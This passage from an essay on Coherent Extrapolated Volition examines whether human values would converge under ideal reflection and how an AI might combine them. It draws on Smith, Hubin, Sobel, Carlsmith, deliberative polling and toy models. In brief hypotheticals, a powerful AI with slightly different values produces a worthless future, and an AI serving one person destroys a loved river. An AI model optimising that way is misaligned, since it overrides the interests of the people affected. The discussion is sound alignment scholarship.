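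Better self-control would let people act on such judgements, but their judgements could still differ. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can reduce or increase spread. A man who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become might carry that uncertainty into millions of later choices.

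An extrapolation could instead handle the zealot by going back to a point before the false belief. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses a believer who thinks goodness is whatever God commands, and then concludes there is no God. The believer could despair, or look for the closest thing to God and obey that. The article favors a third option, setting the theory aside and working out afresh what to do with the feelings that came before it. For the zealot, this might mean returning to a simple wish for wrongdoers not to get away with it, which need not involve hell.

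Going back can undo good principles, because people have reached some of their best ones through beliefs that may be false. Arbital notes that Christian theology helped inspire opposition to slavery, partly through the belief that God created all souls equal. People also have to learn the belief that every sentient being has rights. An extrapolation that discarded every conviction with a factual mistake in its history might discard this one along with the wish for hell.

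Other moral theories involve no obvious mistake. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes firmly in private property. Her libertarian parents told her, accurately, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. Someone with socialist parents might have heard equally accurate accounts of how factory workers were treated and reached a different theory. Each might feel that an AI was not helping them if it discarded their theory.

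Arbital considers three rules for cases like these without choosing one. An extrapolation could keep people's explicit moral theories unless doing so would be an enormous stretch, be more sceptical of theories reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings people had before they theorised. The first rule preserves the most disagreement, and Arbital warns that so many arbitrary group beliefs might never fit together. The third would remove much of what separates Alice from the socialist, but the result might be selfish and angry, with most of people's altruism gone.

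Even the third rule would probably leave Anna's love of the river intact, because that love, though learned, has never been a theory. An extrapolation that went back to people's untheorised feelings could therefore remove many differences between their moral doctrines and still leave the differences between their personal attachments.

### When a desire could mean several things

People sometimes find out that what they thought was one thing is really two. Suppose Mei likes heat in her mouth, whether from hot soup or chilli peppers, and has never distinguished between the two sensations. The mistake is easy to make because the chemical that makes chillies hot activates the same nerve receptor as high temperature. Then she learns that temperature has to do with the motion of molecules, and that a chilli still tastes hot straight from the fridge. She could now value temperature, spiciness,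 both or neither.

Better reasoning doesn't tell her which to choose. In Arbital's version of the example, people value warmth in the world around them and have grouped chilli peppers with fireplaces. When warmth turns out to be several different things, Arbital's default is that each keeps the value warmth had. But someone who stopped valuing warmth altogether would also be consistent and would see no reason to start again, so wanting to be consistent can't settle the question for a person who hasn't decided.

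The problem isn't limited to food. de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory that doesn't treat atoms as distinct objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in the theory. One solution is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its theory changes. This would work for Mei if she only wanted the sensation, because either soup or chillies would satisfy her. It wouldn't work for Anna, who wants the river to be there whether or not she perceives it.

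Arbital suggests a different approach: imagining having grown up knowing the truth and asking what one would have come to value. For a learned desire, the answer depends on the person's reward history. Perhaps Mei grew up in a cold house where hot soup was the best part of the day. If she had always known the difference between warmth and spice, she would probably have come to love warmth. Her friend Omar learned to like heat from his grandmother's curries, which the family often ate cold the next morning, so he would probably have come to love spice. Before they learned about chillies, Mei and Omar both said they liked heat and ordered the same dishes. Learning a true fact has left them wanting different things.

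The answer might also be unclear for Mei herself. If she had known the difference as a child, she might have paid attention to different things and asked for different meals, and one especially good curry could have changed what she came to love. Mei might decide to divide her desire, 70% for temperature and 30% for spice, or she might find that small changes in how she imagines her childhood give different results. The extrapolation would again have spread, this time because of rewards she never received.

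Anna's desire could also turn out to be ambiguous. Suppose engineers offer to move the river into a new channel a kilometre away, leaving the old bank dry. Anna has never needed to know whether she loves the water, the bank or the view from where she sat, because they have always come together. If she decides by thinking about what made the evening matter, she will probably choose the bank. Someone who learned to swim in the same river might choose the water, even though both would have said before the offer that they wanted to save the river.

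### Experiments on deliberation

Researchers have tested how a few days of information and discussion affect people's opinions, although no experiment can put people through an ideal reflection. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, then give participants balanced briefing materials, moderated small-group discussions, and a chance to question experts. At the end, the organisers ask the same questions again.

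*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports a poll in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. A control group answered the same surveys without taking part. The participants' views on policy became much less polarised by party. For example, support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live and work in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

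Other polls give less reason to expect people to become more alike. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined how opinions changed within small groups in 21 deliberative polls, across 2,601 group-issue pairs. They asked whether discussion moves people towards the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to the idea of extrapolated volition. One of their worries was that social pressure might make group members more similar, but they found at most a faint tendency for this to happen.

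The two findings are compatible. Fishkin and colleagues measured the distance between the parties on issues that divided them sharply, and that distance can shrink while the individuals in a discussion group go on disagreeing. People may also come to agree on what the question is while still wanting opposite answers. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, found that after deliberating, more participants ranked the options as if they lay along a single line, such as from least to most public spending. The effect was stronger for issues that had received little public attention.

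AI systems can now do some of the mediator's work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted statements it predicted the group would endorse. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their positions also moved closer together, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

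This is weak evidence about what people would want for its own sake after ideal reflection. People's opinions about a policy depend heavily on what they think it will do. A Democrat who learned what the newborn bonds would cost could turn against them and still care about poor children as much as before. A group can also endorse a statement because it is broad enough to suit members with different aims, or because it describes a fair compromise. Both kinds of agreement are useful, but neither requires anyone's intrinsic desires to change.

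The participants in each experiment also usually came from a single country, so the experiments provide little evidence about differences that people learn from their cultures. Participants deliberated for only a weekend, whereas Yudkowsky imagines decades of growth. A better test would follow people for years and ask what they would still want if it no longer brought them anything else. A deliberative poll about dams might well change Anna's vote, but the organisers would ask about policy and would not learn whether she had stopped loving the river.

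## Whether people who start from different desires would agree in the end

The debate about where decades of reflection would lead relies mostly on arguments about what reasoning can do. Some philosophers expect reflection to lead everyone to the same desires, in which case the twins' different histories would not matter in the end. Others expect it to leave people about as far apart as they started, or much further apart.

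### Smith's case for agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would come to have the same desires. He defined fully rational people as having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly. The argument is part of his theory of normative reasons, the considerations that justify an action. On this theory, people have a reason to do whatever their fully rational selves would want them to do.

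Smith relied mainly on correct deliberation. This includes finding the best means to one's ends and imagining the options vividly, but Smith thought the most important part was trying to justify one's desires systematically. People do this by looking for general desires that make sense of their particular ones, then adding or dropping desires until they fit together better. Brandt relied on vivid facts to weaken desires, whereas Smith expected this search for unity to create new ones as well.

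*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the sort of case that best suits Smith's view. Two people each want their own friends to flourish and don't care about strangers. When they try to justify this, neither can find a difference between friends and strangers that seems relevant. Both come to want everyone to flourish, so they end up with the same desire although they began by caring about different people.

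Smith held that the desires people would end up with don't depend at all on the ones they start with, so every possible rational being, human or not, would agree. According to Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Smith thought the best explanation was that people are discovering the same unobvious moral truths. He added that argument had helped to end disagreements that once looked as entrenched as today's.

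### Tastes and ideals

No amount of reasoning seems likely to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith accepted this and proposed treating such a preference as part of a person's circumstances. He preferred beer, but he could agree that a bar's good wine would give him a reason to go there if he preferred wine. A wine drinker could say the same about beer. They would order different drinks but agree about what anyone with a given preference should do.

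For many learned desires, people who lack the desire can still agree that it would give them reasons if they had it. Ben hates sitting still, but he can agree that he would have a reason to go fishing if he enjoyed it as much as Anna does.

Sobel uses philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to show where the treatment stops working. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he would like it, so his dislike is a taste. He wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be, so his opposition to cruelty is an ideal. We can classify a desire by asking what the person who has it wants to happen if they lose it.

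| Learned desire | What the person wants for the case in which the desire has gone | Can Smith treat it as a circumstance? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring wine to beer | To drink whatever they then like | Yes |
| Enjoying fishing | To spend Saturdays on whatever they then enjoy | Yes |
| Refusing to do slipshod work | To go on working carefully | No |
| Wanting sinners to suffer | For sinners to suffer anyway | No |

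Anna's love of the river could be a taste, in Gibbard's sense, or an ideal. It is a taste, however deep, if she wouldn't mind a dam in a future where she had stopped caring about the river. If she wants the river left alone even then, it is an ideal.

Sobel concludes that full agreement would require people to agree about which desires are mere tastes and to share the same ideals. At present, people disagree about both. Some want to dress fashionably even if they stopped caring about fashion, while others think clothes are a matter of taste. Everyone could avoid the problem by treating all their desires as tastes, but then Gibbard would have to approve of his being cruel in any situation where he enjoyed it.

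Some ideals apply only to the person who holds them. A workman who refuses to do slipshod work may not think that people who care less about quality are irrational. Gibbard calls such ideals existential, because they are choices about what kind of person to be. Sobel points out that they are awkward for Smith. If all fully rational people had the same ideals, the workman would be wrong to think that reason leaves the matter open. Since fully rational people have no false beliefs, becoming fully rational would put an end to existential ideals. Many commitments that people learn from a trade, a teacher or a religion are of this kind, and it is hard to see what mistake they all involve.

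Smith's treatment fails most clearly when people have opposed desires about how everyone should live. Suppose Ines grew up happily in a village where neighbours shared meals and raised one another's children. She now wants everyone to live in close communities, including people who would rather be left alone. Viktor was miserable in a similar village and wants nobody to live like that. Smith's treatment requires Viktor to agree that he should promote close communities if he had Ines's desire. But Viktor opposes such communities no matter who wants them. Even if he did agree, he and Ines would still want incompatible societies, because they would agree only about what each has reason to do, as two opposing generals might agree that each has reason to attack.

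### Doubts about what reasoning can do

Sobel doubts that the history of moral argument supports Smith. Many of the arguments that produced agreement contained mistakes of fact or logic. Some persuaded people who were in no position to object, or who already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and education. Religious authority also played a large part, and better-informed people might not accept it. Good evidence for Smith would be a series of cases in which sound arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel thinks Smith has not provided such a series.

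Forethought gives an example of agreement that came about through outside pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century, and the US government put the Church under intense pressure to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. An extrapolation in which people grow up together might produce agreement through similar pressure, but people might not want such agreement to count.

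Hubin accepts that facts can change even an intrinsic desire if they bear on something the person cares about more, as when a man loses his love of dangerous sports after learning how much they frighten his family. But he imagines one person who wants others to flourish for its own sake, and another who wants others to suffer and die for its own sake. Each could make their desires as unified as possible without moving any closer to the other.

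Perhaps no human being is like the second person, or perhaps everyone like that has other desires that would lead them to change. Hubin replies that this would be a lucky fact about human nature, so any agreement would come from people's humanity and not from their rationality. That is a serious objection to Smith, whose theory requires all rational beings to agree. It matters less for CEV, which extrapolates only human values and so can rely on such a fact. But the fact would be about desires that people already share, so it gives little reason to expect agreement where learning has given them different ones.

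Hubin also asks why a more unified set of desires should be better justified. Suppose someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Wanting all the berries and no citrus fruit would be more unified, but the person has made no error. Learned attachments often lack this unity because chance events produced them. Anna loves one river and is indifferent to most others. Her desires would be more unified if she loved every river or none, but it isn't clear why she should.

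Reflection might even lead people who start with similar desires to disagree more. In another of Hubin's examples, one person wants slightly steeper income taxes than another. As they learn more and look for principles behind their views, one comes to want a radically egalitarian society and the other a government that leaves the economy alone.

Even people who start with identical desires could end up disagreeing. Hubin compares desires with scientific observations, since many theories can fit the same finite data. Suppose that the twins Anna and Clara both want their friends to flourish and have never thought about strangers. Anna decides that her friends matter because they are people, and comes to want everyone to flourish. Clara decides that loyalty is what matters, and comes to want everyone to look after their own friends. Both new desires make sense of the old one. If nothing favours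 either, neither twin's extrapolated volition was settled in advance. In Yudkowsky's terms, both volitions have spread, and the twins could end up disagreeing without any difference in their histories.

### Two parents and one life-preserver

Smith thought that a parent could have a special reason to save their own drowning child rather than two strangers. Howard (2024) argues in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View* that this agent-relative reason is hard to reconcile with convergence. Suppose two children are drowning, each with a parent on the beach, and there is only one life-preserver. Each parent seems to have a special reason to save their own child. But on Smith's theory, people have reason to do what is desirable, and what is desirable is the same for everyone. If it is equally desirable to save either child, neither parent has a special reason. If it is more desirable to save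 one of them, the other child's parent has no reason to put their own child first. If both parents want "my child" to be saved, they still haven't converged, because the phrase refers to a different child for each of them.

Howard's solution is that some aims are especially worth pursuing but available to only one person. Everyone can agree that a parent's aim of saving "my child" is valuable, although nobody else can have that aim, because nobody else can think of the child in that first-personal way. To show that the way a person thinks of an aim can matter, Howard imagines a parent who sees one drowning child as two because of a trick of the light. The parent takes one to be their own child and the other to be a stranger's. Saving either would be the same event, but the aim of saving "my child" is worthier of the parent's desire.

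This lets each parent put their own child first without either being wrong about what is valuable. But there is still only one life-preserver, and the parents can agree about the value of their aims without settling who should get it. Similarly, everyone could agree that it is worth Anna's while to save "the place where I had my first kiss" and still vote for the dam.

### What Smith now defends

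In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that his original argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires and Shcanlon with contractualist ones, which concern principles that people could justify to one another.

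To say that either has reasoned badly, Smith needs a way to identify good premises. He can't define them as the ones that lead to the right desires, because the right desires are supposed to be whatever good reasoners converge on. In 1994 he tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits he couldn't define these faults without assuming which desires were right.

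Smith's new argument starts from the idea that an agent is something that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Agents can be better or worse at this, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts. An ideal agent would reliably do what it had most reason to do. Other agents could interfere with this, and so could the agent's own earlier self if it had different desires. Smith argues that agents are most reliable when they all have two strong desires: that everyone have the ability to learn and to satisfy their desires, and that they themselves not interfere with anyone who is doing so without interfering with others. He therefore counts these desires as part of being an ideal agent, so all ideal agents share them.

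Smith now thinks that ideal agents could otherwise want very different things. In 1994 he argued that a desire carries no authority if it depends on an arbitrary fact about the person, which would have counted against Anna's love of the river. Sobel objected that liking chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, whether or not every rational being would like it. On Smith's original view, if ideal agents' desires failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain. Smith now holds a view close to Sobel's and writes that it is up to each person how to live.

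This more limited agreement would protect many learned desires, since Anna could go on loving the river while Clara pursued something else. It would not protect Ines's wish to make everyone live in close communities, because she could satisfy it only by interfering with people who refused. Helping people also sometimes conflicts with leaving them alone, and Smith grants that his argument leaves the weights of these two desires extremely vague. He expects people to settle many of the details by agreeing on social rules.

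Extrapolation also might not give everyone these two desires. Hubin warned that anyone can easily secure convergence by building the right desires into the definition of rationality. Smith tries to avoid this by deriving the two desires from what makes an agent reliable. But Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, might understand the derivation and still prefer to dominate everyone. Smith could say that Dennis is not an ideal agent, but if extrapolating Dennis means only giving him more knowledge and more time to think, he might keep his ambition.

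### Why reflection might drive people apart

Nearly everyone today agrees that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought doubts that this agreement would last. People with different intrinsic desires all want these things because they are useful for almost any purpose. Disagreement will become more obvious once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants would support the same medical research today. With far more advanced technology, the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might think such a life had little value.

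How to weigh one good against another is only one of the "free parameters" that Forethought thinks facts and consistency leave open. Two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters must still decide which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight people give a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple principle, and how far they are willing to move from their present desires.

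A learned leftover could affect these choices as well as the desires a person starts with. Suppose Anna refuses to accept any conclusion that means giving up the river, while Clara will accept whatever conclusion an argument supports. They could read the same books in the same order and disagree more afterwards.

People may also not want to act on the results of reflection. In an example from Forethought, someone buying their partner a birthday present suspects that after years of ethical thought they would see no justification for putting their partner's interests above anyone else's. Most people would probably buy the present anyway. CEV lets people limit what an extrapolation takes into account, so they could differ in how much reflection they allowed to count.

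Forethought doubts the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Anything that made people agree in that much detail would probably be a feature of the world, such as a moral truth or the quality of certain experiences, and other intelligent beings might respond to it too. But Forethought is asking about very precise agreement, which people would need if small errors could lose most of the value of the future. People could fail to reach that and still agree about many things that matter.

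### Two models of reflection

A simple way to compare the two outcomes is to represent a person's values as a position on a line. This leaves out a lot, since people's values differ in many ways at once.

If two people both move halfway towards the same point with each step of reflection, the gap between them halves every time, wherever that point is. People who start 8 units apart are 4 apart after one step and 1 apart after three. Each shared fishing trip likewise halved the gap between the twins' stored values when the learning rate was 0.5.

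Suppose instead that at each step, each person moves one unit left or right at random, independently of the other. Each step adds 1 to the variance of each person's position, so the variance of the gap between them after t steps is 2t. The standard deviation of the gap, which indicates its typical size, is √(2t). After 100 steps this is √200, or about 14 units, even if the two people started with identical values.

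| Steps of reflection | Gap if it halves at each step | Standard deviation of the gap between two random walkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 4.5 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 141.4 |

If the gap between people's desires halves at each step, their starting points hardly matter. Even a gap of 8,000 would fall below 8 after ten steps. If their desires change at random instead, starting close together hardly helps them agree, because the later changes soon matter more.

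Real reflection could involve both a common pull and some randomness. If each step halves the gap between two people and then adds a random move by each person, the standard deviation of the gap settles at about 1.6. Even a weak pull makes a large difference. If each step removes only 1% of the gap, the standard deviation levels off at about 10, whereas with no pull it exceeds 140 after 10,000 steps.

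But the pull leads to agreement only if it is towards the same point for everyone. Suppose Hubin's two taxpayers start 1 unit apart, and the arguments they find convincing draw them towards points that are 20 units apart. If each moves halfway to their own point at every step, the gap grows to 10.5, then to 15.25, and approaches 20, without any randomness. Learned leftovers could have this effect if they led different people to find different arguments convincing.

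Which model fits better depends partly on whether anything corrects people who move in the wrong direction. Evidence corrects beliefs, so the halving model suits learned estimates such as Clara's low opinion of fishing. *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith's essay on how far human values differ, quotes Yudkowsky's view that nothing comparable corrects a choice of ultimate goals. If he is right, intrinsic desires could drift much more freely. The halving model would apply more widely if people could discover moral truths and would then want to act on them. Forethought thinks that even if such truths exist, people might avoid learning them, or might learn them without wanting to act on them.

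People who hear the same arguments and talk to one another will tend to move in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.9 between their steps, the standard deviation of the gap between them after 100 steps would be about 4.5, compared with 14 if they reflected independently. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up together should therefore slow any drift apart, even if it doesn't pull them towards a particular answer.

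Some evidence comes from simulations of reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated agents that considered cases one at a time. For example, someone who wants to maximise average well-being might hear an argument that eugenics would do so, and still feel that eugenics is wrong. They could ignore the feeling, put the case aside, change the principle or apply it less strictly. Agents that made such choices alone tended to diverge, sometimes even when they started with the same principles. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities reach agreement, interaction between their members has probably helped.

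Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a different model and got a more encouraging result. Across 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each with two different starting positions, reflective equilibrium didn't always lead to a single answer but increased agreement.

These simulations concern judgements and principles rather than desires, and the sentences in Freivogel's simulations had no content, so they can't show how far apart real people would end up. But they suggest that reflection could bring people closer together without making them agree completely, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether people reflect alone.

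### When small differences become large

How much a remaining difference matters depends on how much power people have to act on it. Yudkowsky has argued that a very powerful AI with values slightly different from ours could create a future we would find worthless. For example, an AI that ignored boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith asks why the same argument would not apply to differences between humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences in a simulated world. If they still held these views after reflection, Yudkowsky might value their ideal future little more than one full of paperclips.

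The argument depends on the fact that values which agree in familiar cases can conflict in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares this to train lines around San Francisco. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in the opposite direction. Similarly, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants only to minimise suffering might support the same charities today. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with blissful minds and the second might leave it empty.

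People with different desires can want the same changes in everyday life but disagree once they have more control over outcomes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Hugo cares only about pleasure. Petra cares about pleasure and contact with reality, and thinks each is worthless without the other. If p is the amount of pleasure and c the amount of contact with reality, Hugo's satisfaction is p and Petra's is p × c. In everyday life c stays at about 5, so both welcome anything that raises p. But suppose Hugo gains the power to divide 10 units between the two however he likes. He chooses 10 units of pleasure and no contact with reality, which is worth 10 to him and nothing to Petra. She would have chosen 5 of each, which is worth 25 to her.

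The outcome is much milder if they value the same things with slightly different weights. Suppose Hugo's satisfaction is p + 0.9c and Petra's is 0.9p + c. Hugo still chooses 10 units of pleasure, which is now worth 9 to Petra out of a possible 10. So a small difference in values doesn't always become a large one, even under extreme optimisation. The danger is greatest when one person gives no weight to something another considers essential.

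Carlsmith recognises that the argument needs a better account of when values diverge. He cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who objects that Yudkowsky's examples each leave out an entire component of human values. A face without a nose looks very wrong, but AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Humans who grow up in similar ways might not leave out whole components of one another's values either. But if Allport was right that many people entirely lack some supposedly universal needs, such gaps might be fairly common.

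Strong optimisation can also turn a mere difference into a conflict. Clara has nothing against the river, and her indifference does it no harm today. But a powerful AI that served only Clara might destroy the river to put the valley to a use she liked slightly better.

### What could keep disagreement small

Some desires are satiable, meaning a limited amount is enough to satisfy them. Anna wants one river left undammed, and a second river would not make her twice as satisfied. Desires for particular places and people are often like this, so many desires left over from a person's learning history would take only a small share of a rich world's resources to satisfy. People who still disagreed could then bargain more easily. By contrast, someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss are twice as good as 1,000 can always use more resources.

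A more hopeful version of this reply is that once people have satisfied their selfish desires, they will spend most of what they have on others. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that needs evidence, and the evidence so far is not very encouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their combined wealth but give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Even people who became more generous might disagree about what was good for others.

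Carlsmith doesn't accept the bleak conclusion his argument seems to lead to. Taken to its limit, the argument would imply that people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. He thinks many humans, given complete power, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips, and that much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with such power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws and other people's power limit what anyone can do.

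Carlsmith also mentions that people who reflect might deliberately avoid conclusions that depend on the path they happened to take. Anna might notice that her first kiss could easily have happened somewhere else, and decide that the river shouldn't affect what she wants for the world. If everyone discounted their accidents, their wishes might become more alike. Carlsmith regards this as another convenient hypothesis. Many people would also refuse to discount their love for their partner, although they could easily have met someone else.

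In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that if humans' values really diverged so much, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because it would fill the world with people who wanted other things. The reader thought this was clearly false. Byrnes, whose account of desire fits Anna's case well, replied that Carlsmith was talking about extreme power, and that it was at least possible that one person's ideal universe would horrify another. In ordinary life, though, people share many concerns. For example, almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

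Byrnes added that most people care about others and their preferences as ends in themselves. He guessed that only about 1% of people treat others purely transactionally. The other reader thought this overstated the role of kindness, since selfish people also have good reasons to trade, keep promises and obey the law. The disagreement matters because those reasons could disappear if someone became powerful enough not to need anyone else, whereas real concern for others might remain.

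If reflection preserved people's concern for others, they could come to agree about what to do while still loving different things. Suppose a reservoir in the valley would benefit Clara by 3 but harm Anna by 10, because Anna would lose the river. If Clara gives Anna's loss half the weight of her own, the reservoir is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to her, and she would rather leave the river alone. She wouldn't give way to a zealot who wants sinners to suffer, because she would care about the sinners too.

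## Combining the extrapolated values of many people

Clara might spare the river out of concern for her sister Anna, but she would be weighing only Anna's loss against her own gain. An AI acting for billions of people would need a general method for weighing their desires. It could act only where people agree, average what they want, let their extrapolated selves bargain, or give each person a separate world. Even if reflection preserves every desire left over from a person's learning history, these methods would give those desires very different amounts of influence.

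### Acting only where people agree

In CEV, Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence increases with the number of people who want something, the strength of their feelings and how settled their philosophy is. It decreases when others object, though a muddled objection counts for less. For example, someone is muddled about a banana if he would complain about not getting it but wouldn't want it once he had it. CEV does not work by majority vote, so a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

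Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining people's extrapolated values, but one crude way would be to multiply the percentage of people who want something by the strength of their desire and by its clarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If 60% of people want one outcome with a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.5, that outcome scores 30. If 10% want a conflicting outcome with a strength of 5 and a clarity of 1, it scores 50 and wins.

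Anna would have almost no weight on this scale because she is one of about eight billion people. Even if she cared a million times as much as other people, she would score only about 0.01. A hundred million people who learned the same desire from their culture make up 1.25% of humanity. If their desire had a strength of 5, they would score 6.25, enough to block a mild, muddled wish of 10% of humanity.

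Giving extra weight to a settled philosophy also seems to favour people who learned a doctrine over people who became fond of something. The zealot who wants sinners to suffer may have spent years working out why they should, and that wish would then get more weight than Anna's fondness for rivers, which has no philosophy behind it.

Yudkowsky expected some learned hostility to cancel out. He wrote that Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so Gandhi's and King's wishes add up. This is a good reason to expect more agreement on kindness than on hatred. But hatreds cancel only if the two sides are about equally large and equally angry. If a hundred million people hate a group of one million, the smaller group would need help from people who don't share the hatred. Love of a particular place also doesn't add up the way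 love of everyone does, since Anna's wish to save her river doesn't support someone else's wish to save a forest.

CEV protects Anna by setting a higher bar for making things happen than for preventing them. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, the AI would need broad agreement before it dammed Anna's river.

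A power company might still build the dam, and the AI would need some agreement among people to stop it. People are unlikely to agree on protecting this river in particular. They might agree that nobody should destroy a place someone loves without a good reason, since most people love some place. But they might still disagree about whether cheaper electricity is a good enough reason.

Where people don't agree, as with pizza toppings, CEV leaves the choice to them. Arbital adds that if extrapolated volitions agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a bad definition of volition. Leaving a choice alone works less well for a valley than for toppings, because doing nothing to a valley also has consequences, and some people will like those consequences more than other people will.

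Yudkowsky came to see his rules about coherence as only a guess at what people would choose. He worried that if every change required a compromise, people could never agree to stop compromising, so he thought a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure. He guessed that people would choose a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, and would not want an AI to optimise every detail of their lives. Anna could do well under such rules. But the design does not guarantee protection for unusual desires, and Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group, it might vote to exclude the other 20%.

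### Averaging what people want

Averaging takes every volition into account, including those on which people disagree. The best-known argument for it is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which require consistent choices between risky options. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and prefers one whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how Anna's love of the river compares with Clara's love of the cinema.

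An example shows what averaging does to learned leftovers. A town of 10,000 people has to choose one time for the music in the main square to stop each night. If people had only their inborn desires, they would all want it to stop at the same time, s, which is 11 pm. But experience has changed what they want. One man spent the best nights of his youth dancing in the square, and one woman learned to love silence on her grandfather's farm. Person i's ideal time is:

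x_i = s + e_i

Here e_i is the number of hours by which experience has moved that person's ideal. These shifts are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If the music stops at time y, person i's loss is (x_i − y)², so being two hours from one's ideal is four times as bad as being one hour from it.

The total loss is smallest when y is the mean of everyone's ideal times. The shifts almost cancel in that mean. Its standard deviation around s is 2/√10,000 = 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute, so the town chooses almost exactly 11 pm. Each person's expected loss is 4 × (1 − 1/10,000), just under the 4 it would have been if the mayor had picked 11 pm without asking anybody. The town makes nearly the same decision as it would have if nobody had learned anything, and a typical resident still wants the music to stop about two hours earlier or later.

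Yudkowsky's guess that individual details might hardly affect CEV is plausible for much the same reason. He suggested that an AI might predict the wishes of a whole planet more reliably than those of one person. For example, it might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would agree with some proposal. He also recognised that a solution suited to the whole population may not match any individual's best decision. Personal differences can therefore matter a great deal to individuals even when they have almost no effect on the collective decision.

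Differences that people learn from a shared culture don't cancel in this way. Suppose 6,000 of the residents grew up with late evenings, which moved their ideal times 3 hours later on average. The other 4,000 grew up among early risers, which moved theirs 1 hour earlier. The mean is now 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 hours after 11 pm, or 12.24 am. If both groups were a thousand times larger, the personal shifts would matter even less, but the mean would still be 12.24 am. If the groups swapped sizes, it would be 11.36 pm. The decision depends on the share of residents who happened to grow up in each culture.

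People who want different closing times can compromise on one in between, but some disagreements have no sensible midpoint. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would want to program an AI with a figure halfway between theirs, but they could agree to let it work out the answer from the evidence. Some conflicting desires also have no sensible midpoint. A dam of half the height might flood the bank where Anna sat and still produce too little electricity to be worth building. Evidence could not settle the matter for Anna and the dam's supporters as it could for the scientists, but they might agree on a fair procedure for deciding.

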